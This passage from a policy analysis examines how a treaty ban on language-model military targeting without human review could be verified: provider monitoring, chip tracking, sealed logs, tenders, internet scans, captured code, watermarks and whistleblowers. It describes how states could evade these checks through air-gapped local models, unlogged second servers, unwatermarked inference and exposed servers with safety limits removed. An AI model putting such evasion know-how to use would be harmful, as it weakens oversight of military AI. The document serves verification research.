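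In the newest figures, from December, Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no better open-weight model had appeared since. The best US open-weight model, Ergo, was 175 days behind at release. He compared only models the public could use, so developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

AISI estimated in July that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, whereas open-weight models had been six to ten months behind through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on short exercises, but on a simulated attack against a company network it matched only a model nearly seven months older. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar figure for its successor, GLM-5.3.

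A few months can make a large difference to an attack. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, completed an average of 17 of 32 steps on the same simulated network, while the best US models completed 28.5.

The estimates vary partly because the researchers used different tests. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If that applied to Epoch AI's estimate of four months, the true lag would be close to the eight months that CAISI measured for DeepSeek. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag might grow to nine months, because the United States had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and closed developers had made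 their models harder to copy.

### Whether targeting needs the best model

A lag matters only if the older model can't do the job, and the planning tool's three short requests require little capability. In 2024, when large language models were much weaker, Shoker and colleagues listed selecting targets as one of the models' possible uses. On Epoch AI's index, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129, while gpt-oss-120b, which fits on a single 80 GB chip, scores 141. The index doesn't measure targeting, but it gives no reason to think that an army would need a better open-weight model to break the targeting rule.

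Smaller machines may soon be enough for more of this work. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of the best models within a year or less.

An army might need a better model for a harder version of the task, such as finding targets in weeks of drone footage, intercepted calls and contradictory reports, where a weaker model would miss more and invent more. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models had slipped behind on a test of how often models make things up, although Moonshot claims to have cut such errors in K3.1 Pro by 65 per cent. An army that cared about accuracy might therefore prefer a closed model. But the targeting rule applies to bad nominations as well as good ones, so an army satisfied with a mediocre list could break the rule with a weaker model on its own server.

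The army might not need a language model. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) points out that Gospel and Lavender, two systems associated with Israeli targeting in Gaza, are not foundation models, the general-purpose kind behind ChatGPT. It adds that a narrow model built for one military purpose can do that job better than a foundation model. Such a system would fall outside the targeting rule, which covers only general-purpose language models, and no AI provider would have records of it.

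### How monitoring drives users away

Requiring providers to report on military customers would drive away the users it was meant to find, because an army that was breaking the treaty would have a strong reason to download a model and run it on its own hardware. A compliant army would have little to fear from staying with its provider.

Suppose 20 headquarters break the targeting rule, 12 of them through monitored services, and the providers' detectors catch 80 per cent of those 12, or about ten. After the treaty takes effect, nine of the 12 switch to local models, and the detectors now catch only two or three. Reported breaches have fallen by three quarters, and a minister could cite this as proof that the treaty works, although all 20 headquarters are still breaking the rule.

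Users do move when a provider acts against them. The Israeli military reportedly took its phone recordings out of Microsoft's data centre after *The Guardian* wrote about them, and the Chinese operation against Sanae Takaichi apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help. Neither case shows a state adopting a local model to avoid treaty monitoring, so the size of the effect is unknown. Moving to local hardware also isn't proof of cheating. AISI counts keeping data away from model providers among the benefits of open weights, and an army has ordinary reasons to want that.

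The main reply is that local models are a nuisance to run and monitored services are cheap. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro. At those prices, the three requests the planning tool makes for each list cost about 3.3 cents, and a list every hour for a year costs about $290. To run the same model on its own hardware, the army would need at least 18 chips and people to maintain them. It would also have to download, test and install each newer model it wanted.

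Some users with access to good open-weight models have still chosen a monitored one. The user who built the software with Taiwanese targets used Claude, and ByteDance engineers reportedly got around Anthropic's ban to use it too, even though Chinese companies publish the leading open-weight models. They apparently considered Claude's convenience or quality worth the risk of exposure.

This evidence leaves out anyone who had already moved to a local model. Closed models may also be losing their appeal. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that nobody had used DeepSeek-R1, a celebrated open-weight model of early 2025, for economically valuable work. They judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, by contrast, could do many of the coding and other tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

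Cost and inconvenience probably matter least to an army headquarters, which has a budget for servers and already keeps its secrets on isolated networks. They matter more to a contractor, a small unit or an officer in a hurry. Monitoring would probably catch more of these users than commanders running a planned targeting programme.

### What silence proves

Suppose providers report no breach by an army for a year. How much this should reassure a verifier depends on how likely the providers were to detect a breach, which requires both that the army used a monitored service and that the detector worked. If cheating armies use a monitored service 25 per cent of the time, and the detector catches 80 per cent of those cases, providers detect only 20 per cent of cheating.

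Let p be the verifier's estimate, before the year began, of the chance that the army cheats, and d the chance that cheating would show up. If honest armies never set off a false alarm, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

chance of cheating after silence = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If p is 30 per cent, 300 of every 1,000 armies like this one cheat and 700 don't. If the providers expose 20 per cent of the cheats, they catch 60 and miss 240. The unexposed armies are then 240 cheats and 700 honest armies, so the chance that an unexposed army is cheating is 240 out of 940, or about 26 per cent. If the providers exposed 90 per cent of the cheats, they would miss only 30, and the chance would fall to 30 out of 730, or about 4 per cent.

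| Chance that cheating would show up | Chance of cheating after silence, starting from 30% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 90% | 4% |

In the first row, the army would certainly use an isolated server if it cheated, so the lack of reports from providers is no evidence that it is complying, however good their detectors are.

Waiting longer helps less than it would if each year brought an independent chance of exposure, because an army that runs its targeting model locally this year will probably do so next year too. With an independent 20 per cent chance each year, ten silent years would reduce the 30 per cent chance of cheating to about 4 per cent. Suppose instead that 300 of 1,000 armies cheat, and that a quarter of the cheats always use monitored services while the rest never do. Even if the providers eventually caught every army in that quarter, 225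 cheats would remain among 925 silent armies, so the chance that a silent army is cheating could never fall below about 24 per cent.

False alarms make silence slightly less reassuring, because fewer of the silent armies are honest. If cheating sets off an alarm 20 per cent of the time and 10 per cent of honest armies also set one off, silence would lower the probability of cheating only from 30 per cent to about 28 per cent.

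Governments would also start with different suspicions. With the same 20 per cent chance of exposure and no false alarms, if the providers reported no cheating, a rival that began the year 60 per cent sure the army was cheating would end it about 55 per cent sure, while an ally that began 5 per cent sure would end it about 4 per cent sure. Both could fully accept the providers' report and still disagree about the army almost as much as before.

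## Signals that remain when no provider can see the use

An army that runs a downloaded model on an isolated server still has to buy chips, set up the software and tell some of its staff what the machine is for. A verifier that learns nothing from providers can look for traces of these steps. A purchase record may show that the army has a model or the hardware to run one, and an electricity meter may show that the hardware is working. To prove a breach of the targeting rule, the verifier also needs evidence of what the server is used for, because it could be sorting supply reports.

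### Chips, power and buildings

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the US think tank IAPS, similarly has separate checks for where a chip is, who has it and what they use it for. Sales records help with the first two, but they may stop at the first buyer. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, told Reuters that it can't track individual resales. According to C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China in September 2026 through universities and through countries in Southeast Asia. The army headquarters would need only eight chips to run Amazon's Ergo or 24 to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, so its purchase would be easy to miss.

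A chip could also report where it is. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, calls for location tracking of American AI chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In the most discussed method, a computer at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the computer times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres and the chip is within 400 kilometres of the computer. A slow reply proves much less, because a detour or a busy network could have caused the delay. Scher and Thiergart see the key as the main weakness, since anyone who extracts it can have another machine answer from a permitted place.

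*Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, assesses such methods for US export controls. It found timed messages more cost-effective than physical inspections, but concluded that the best approach would probably combine the messages with a small number of inspections. A server on an air-gapped network can't answer a message. If the army moved a registered chip onto such a network, the chip would stop replying, and a treaty could give the verifier the right to ask why. If the army said the chip had broken, an inspector could ask to see the chip with that serial number. This check would miss chips that were never registered.

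Electricity use is a weaker signal. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, and the heating or air conditioning in a headquarters may vary by more than that within an hour. The sites that concern Baker and colleagues are much larger. Five thousand such chips would draw more than 6 megawatts before cooling, so a site with that many would need a large power connection and may show up on infrared satellite images.

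A state that hides a site of this size may also expose itself in other ways. For example, Baker and colleagues point out that it could build a data centre underwater, but might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of doing so, whose staff could reveal the project. An army that puts one server in a basement does not need to hire such a company.

The American–Soviet arms treaties protected remote monitoring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten treaty clauses that forbid interference with the other side's satellites and similar means of monitoring, and seven that forbid concealment, all in bilateral treaties. A new treaty could copy these clauses, but keeping a server indoors would hardly count as concealment.

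An army can also hide a small deployment inside a large, declared one, because even a small error in a data centre's accounts can conceal the production of thousands of target lists a day. Baker and colleagues expect power sensors to fail at small scale for this reason. They think security features built into chips, or taps on the network cables, might work at that scale, but the army would have to use those chips or let inspectors install the taps.

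Some hardware measures would, by design, allow the use that the targeting rule restricts. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the data that can pass in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The limit would leave enough capacity for users' text but too little for the group to join a large training run elsewhere. An inspector could certify that the limit worked even while the chips were being used to write target lists.

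### Logs the army keeps itself

The army could keep the records that no provider has. Its log might be more useful than a commercial provider's, because officers may receive, review and approve target lists on the same classified network. The system could record each prompt and answer, who opened the list and when, and when that person approved it. Claude Gov already stores risk scores on the customer's side.

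For an isolated network, the procedure might look like this:

1. At the end of each day, the system seals its records under a single hash.
2. An officer copies the hash, typically 64 characters long, onto paper and gives it to the verifier, so nobody has to connect the network to anything.
3. On an agreed date, the verifier chooses some hours at random and asks for every record from them.
4. Inspectors and officers open those records together.
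5. The inspectors check the records against the hash and look for nominations without a review.

Baker and colleagues estimate that storing prompts and answers adds about 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of running a large model. To store fewer secrets, they suggest that the verifier pick hashes without seeing the text behind them, and that the state keep only the matching records. But if an officer later told the verifier about a particular night, the army might already have lawfully deleted most of that night's records.

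An army would have good reasons to refuse. The readable log would contain a year of its targeting decisions, so a spy who stole it would learn far more than an inspector sampling a few hours. Like token totals, the number of entries might reveal a coming operation. The parties could agree to open only records more than six months old, though the verifier would then find breaches later. Commanders might fear that prosecutors would use the log in a war crimes trial, a risk that a longer delay wouldn't remove.

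An army that agreed to keep sealed records could still cheat by using the logged system for lawful work and sending unreviewed nominations to a second, unlogged server. Nothing in the sealed records would reveal the second server. The army would need one more machine and a few more people who knew about it.

The verifier could look for a second server by starting from the strikes. A treaty might require each strike order to include either the number of the log entry that nominated the target or an officer's signed statement that no language model had nominated it. Inspectors would choose strikes they already knew about from satellite images or witnesses and ask for the paperwork. If they found 300 strikes in a month and the log accounted for 40, the gap wouldn't prove a breach, because people could have chosen the other 260 targets without a model. But the army would have to produce 260 signed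 statements, and inspectors could question the officers who signed them.

### Tenders, contracts and research papers

Much of what outsiders know about military use of open-weight models comes from China, where the People's Liberation Army (PLA) advertises for suppliers and military researchers publish papers.

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described a tool called ChatBIT. They had built it by further training Llama 2 13B, whose weights Meta had published, on 100,000 military dialogue records. They intended it to process intelligence and supply information for operational decisions, and planned to explore command decision-making later. At 16 bits per parameter, a model of this size needs 26 GB of memory, so it fits on one AI chip.

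The ChatBIT paper shows that named military researchers had Meta's model and wanted to use it for military work. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in the Reuters story *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, found no statement in the paper that anyone had put ChatBIT into service, and Reuters could not confirm what the tool could do. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, doubted that so little extra data had achieved much. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called any use by the PLA unauthorised. Meta learned of ChatBIT from people who read the paper, or at least had no telemetry that could have revealed it.

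By 2025 the PLA's requests had shifted to Chinese models. Reuters saw a dozen tenders from that year that indicated use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. These documents are a tiny share of the total, since the PLA's procurement platform posts about 25,000 notices a day. The foundation's findings also don't fully confirm Reuters' findings, because the foundation gave Reuters its report before publication and Reuters couldn't verify every tender the foundation had seen.

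McFaul and Bresnick, two researchers at CSET, reviewed thousands of PLA documents. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that in May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100 chips to use with DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. The request is unusually helpful to a verifier because it identifies the user, the hardware and the models. At 16 bits per parameter, the two models need 140 GB and 64 GB of memory, so both would fit on three of the sixteen chips. However, the laboratory wanted them for modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, not for choosing targets.

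Other requests were for tasks closer to the planning tool's. In August 2025 a PLA unit sought a DeepSeek system that could translate, extract key information, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based command system for groups of unmanned vehicles. Most of the AI chip requests that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed were for chips to be used on the buyer's own premises, where an outside provider would see nothing.

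*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of interest in targeting, drawing on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Some were for decision support on tactical choices such as targeting, and one was for software to correlate intelligence from several sources by target location. Such software may use image recognition or other narrow models, which the targeting rule doesn't cover. Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. The dataset contains no classified documents, and the requests are no longer available online, so other researchers can't easily check them.

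Claims about performance are weaker still. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters couldn't verify this and warned that a patent doesn't necessarily describe working technology. Recorded Future (2025), which studied PLA patents on generative AI for intelligence work, called it "very likely" that the PLA had used models from Meta and DeepSeek, among others.

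Complaints about a model's performance may be more credible than boasts, because the people making them have less reason to exaggerate. The Jamestown Foundation cites Chinese military research that describes a DeepSeek model as sometimes producing unstable or high-risk tactical outputs, including "over-aggressive target assignments". This suggests that someone tested a general-purpose model on assigning targets. It doesn't show that a headquarters used the results or that anyone skipped a review.

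Suppliers' advertisements can add details about hardware. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, from the newsletter chinatechnosphere, reports that the Chinese company DataExa offers a military language model for combat planning and allocating forces. The largest version appears to need six Huawei chips to run locally. The newsletter is a weak source, and a product page shows only what a company wants to sell.

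These documents are strong evidence that Chinese military bodies have open-weight models and want to use them for many kinds of work, but much weaker evidence of regular use in operations. None describes a strike on a target that a model nominated without human review. A verifier could test a tender by looking for the contract award, delivery, engineer's visit and, a year later, support payment that should follow it. An army is unlikely to keep paying for support on a system it has abandoned, so a renewal would be modest evidence that the system is still in use.

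An army could classify its tenders, but then some of the suppliers it wants to reach wouldn't see them. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA described its needs so openly because it was looking for companies outside the traditional defence industry. An army that downloads Kimi and has its own technicians install it doesn't need to issue a tender.

### Servers that anyone can find online

Some people who run models on their own hardware expose them to the internet by mistake or for convenience. Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models, accepts requests only from its own computer by default, but changing one setting lets outsiders connect. *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 report from SentinelLABS, the security company SentinelOne's research team, describes a 293-day search for such machines with Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet. The search found 175,108 of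 them in 130 countries.

When a scanner connects to one of these servers, the server may list its models and whether they can use outside tools, as 48 per cent did. Some also showed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. At least 201 servers had instructions that removed safety limits. If a scan found a server on a defence ministry's network with instructions to rank military targets, it would show possession, activity and something close to purpose.

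The scan rarely shows who owns an exposed server. Between 16 and 19 per cent of the entries had no usable label for the type of network, depending on how the researchers sorted them. More than a third of the machines appeared only once. China had more than 52,000 machines, a little over 30 per cent of the total, according to The Hacker News (2026), but the published count doesn't identify any as military. Strangers can also send requests to an exposed server, so even a confirmed owner may not be responsible for what the model was asked to do.

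An army can avoid detection by internet scans if it keeps the default setting, and the scans can't reach an air-gapped network. They are therefore most likely to catch a careless contractor who tests the planning tool on an office computer before delivering it.

### Captured code and marked text

A program that uses a language model may contain its prompts, and investigators who capture the program can read them. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described LameHug, malware that collected information and files from victims' computers. LameHug sent written instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, and ran the commands it returned. CERT-UA linked the malware with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments associate with Russian military intelligence. LameHug used the model through Hugging Face's online service,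 so a host could have kept records too.

PromptLock shows how easily investigators can misread captured code. In August 2025 the security company ESET reported it as the first known AI-powered ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. It used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, run through Ollama, to write its attack scripts, so it could work without a commercial provider's service. Researchers at New York University then said it was a prototype they had built for a study. ESET had correctly described what the code could do, but nothing in the code showed that it came from a university. A verifier who captures a targeting program might likewise have a test version that no army has used.

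In a war, one side may capture a server from the other. The model's files would prove that the other side had the model, and surviving logs might show what its officers asked and how quickly they acted on the answers. The accused state would say that its enemy had planted the files. The captor could rebut this more convincingly if it let experts from several countries copy the disks before anyone else examined them, and if the logs matched strikes whose details the captor couldn't have known.

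Investigators may also want to identify the model. If the weights are unchanged, their hash will match that of the published files. Compression or further training changes the hash, so developers have experimented with hidden fingerprints, training a model to give an odd, fixed answer to a secret question. Any model that gives that answer probably comes from their weights. The fingerprint may survive some further training, but a user can remove it with heavier changes. Someone also has to put the question to the model, so the fingerprint would help only an inspector inside the headquarters.

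Watermarks can be detected in text after it leaves the site where it was generated. In a common design, the software uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two halves, labeled green and red, and makes the model choose green ones more often. The division changes from token to token, and readers don't notice it. Someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens.

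Suppose somebody leaks a 150-token ranking from the planning tool. Ordinary text of that length would contain about 75 green tokens, give or take six. If the watermark raises the share to 70 per cent, the ranking contains 105, and the chance of getting at least that many by luck is less than one in a million. If an officer's edits destroy the mark in half the tokens, the expected number falls to 90, which roughly one in a hundred ordinary texts would reach by luck. The verifier would then need several leaked rankings to be as sure as before. Short rankings may also carry a weaker mark, because the model has little choice of words when it puts nine letters in order.

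A clear watermark would show that a language model wrote the list, which is one part of proving a nomination. But the inference software usually adds the watermark, and an army that runs its own software can leave it out. Developers can try to train a watermark into the weights instead, though further training may weaken it. Armies may want watermarks for their own security. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Chinese advocates of using DeepSeek recommended "watermark tracing" among their safeguards. But the army would hold the key to its own watermark, so a verifier couldn't read it without the army's help.

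### People who know

Staff can report what technical traces do not show, such as whether the officer on duty reads a target list before approving it. Whistleblower schemes and interviews need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are.

Suppose each person who knows of a breach has an independent 1 per cent chance of telling the verifier in a given year. The chance that at least one of n people tells is then 1 − 0.99^n. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people whom OpenAI listed as contributors to GPT-4. If that many knew of a breach, the chance would be about 94 per cent. If only six technicians knew about a hidden server, it would be about 6 per cent. Baker and colleagues therefore expect these methods to be unreliable for small deployments.

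The targeting rule may be a partial exception. Six people can run a server, but every officer on the targeting staff, and some of those who receive the orders, may know that lists are habitually approved unread. If 60 people know, the same formula gives 45 per cent. The real figure could be much lower, because the army would choose loyal officers and watch them, and because one officer's silence encourages another's. It could also fall if AI agents take over staff work.

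Fear of punishment can keep staff from talking to a verifier. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspected side send relevant staff on regular visits to a building that the verifier secures. All visits would last the same amount of time, so nobody could tell from the length who had talked. Inside, an employee could read what the employer had declared and tell the verifier if it was false. For the targeting rule, an officer might read the statement that someone reviews every nomination and answer only yes or no. An army could accept this more easily than an open conversation about its operations. But it could send only officers who knew nothing, so the verifier would need duty rosters to check the selection.

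Rewards might persuade more people to speak. Baker and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their tips help to produce. They also suggest offering asylum, which an officer might need more than money. Either could attract invented stories, so they recommend paying only after independent confirmation.

Defectors have given both true and false accounts of weapons programmes. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a large Soviet biological weapons programme that a 1972 treaty had banned. British and American experts visited Soviet sites in 1991. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used his story in its case for the 2003 invasion, and he later admitted that he had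 made it up.

States also gather human intelligence and intercept communications without the other side's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. A verifier would still need evidence that all parties can examine.

### The targeting rule on an isolated server

Suppose the headquarters now runs its planning tool on an air-gapped server with a downloaded model. The table applies each signal to that server.

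| Signal | What it could show | How the army could avoid it | Best test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and location checks | Possession | Buy resold or unregistered chips | Ask to see a chip by its serial number |
| Power use and satellite images | Activity, but only at a large site | Nothing needed, since one server is too small | Compare meter readings with declared work |
| The army's sealed log | Activity, purpose and review | Use a second server | Match entries to known strikes |
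| Tenders and contracts | Possession and intended purpose | Classify them or do the work itself | Look for delivery and paid support |
| Internet scans | Possession and activity, sometimes purpose | Keep the server offline | Repeat the scan and confirm the address's owner |
| Captured equipment | Possession, and purpose if logs survive | Encrypt or wipe the disks | Have several countries examine copies |
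| Watermarks in leaked lists | That a model wrote them | Use software that adds no mark | Test several lists together |
| Staff | Activity, purpose and review | Tell few people and watch them | Find a document or an independent witness |

Hardware evidence alone would be a poor reason to inspect. Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 of 1,000 armies break the rule, and that a verifier finds a server purchase by 90 per cent of the cheats and 80 per cent of the honest armies. That makes 270 cheats and 560 honest armies with known purchases. An army in this group would have about a 33 per cent chance of being a cheat, barely more than the 30 per cent chance before the search.

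A tender for a language model that runs on the army's own premises and ranks targets would be stronger evidence. If the verifier finds such tenders for 60 per cent of the cheats and 20 per cent of the honest armies, that is 180 cheats and 140 honest armies, and the chance that an army with a tender is cheating rises to 56 per cent. An officer might also report that colleagues approve the target lists without reading them. If the verifier receives such a report about 10 per cent of the cheats and, through error or malice, 0.5 per cent of the honest armies, 18 cheats and on average 0.7 honest armies have both a tender and a report. The chance that an army with both is cheating is about 96 per cent.

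This calculation assumes that the tender and the report are independent. If the officer had read about the tender in a newspaper and invented the rest, the report would add much less evidence. The combination would also be rare, so a verifier that waited for both would inspect only 18 of the 300 cheats. One that acted on a tender alone would inspect 180 cheats, but also 140 honest armies. Whether inspecting that many honest armies is acceptable depends on how much an inspection burdens them.

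The pace of strikes could take the place of the officer's report. Six officers who do nothing but review targets for a 12-hour shift have 4,320 minutes between them. That allows about 22 minutes per target for 200 strikes, but only about two for 2,000. Satellite images and witnesses could supply the number of strikes, and a duty roster could supply the number of officers. A very high pace would suggest hasty review, though it wouldn't show that a language model had chosen the targets.

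A verifier would therefore have reasonable grounds for an inspection if it had a document connecting a language model to target selection at an identifiable headquarters, and independent evidence that officers there weren't reviewing the results. That evidence might be a staff member's account, a captured log, or a set of strikes that the army's own log didn't explain. Chip records would help inspectors decide which building to visit, but they aren't essential. A tender and a server purchase, without evidence about review, would justify only a request for an explanation. Baker and colleagues would also start with such a request if a finding was ambiguous. If the answer was poor, they would move to a focused investigation and then to narrow but more intrusive checks.

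An army could wipe or remove a server before inspectors arrived. The inspection request should also cover evidence that is harder to replace at short notice: the strike orders for particular dates, the records whose hashes the verifier already holds, and private interviews with the officers on duty on those dates.
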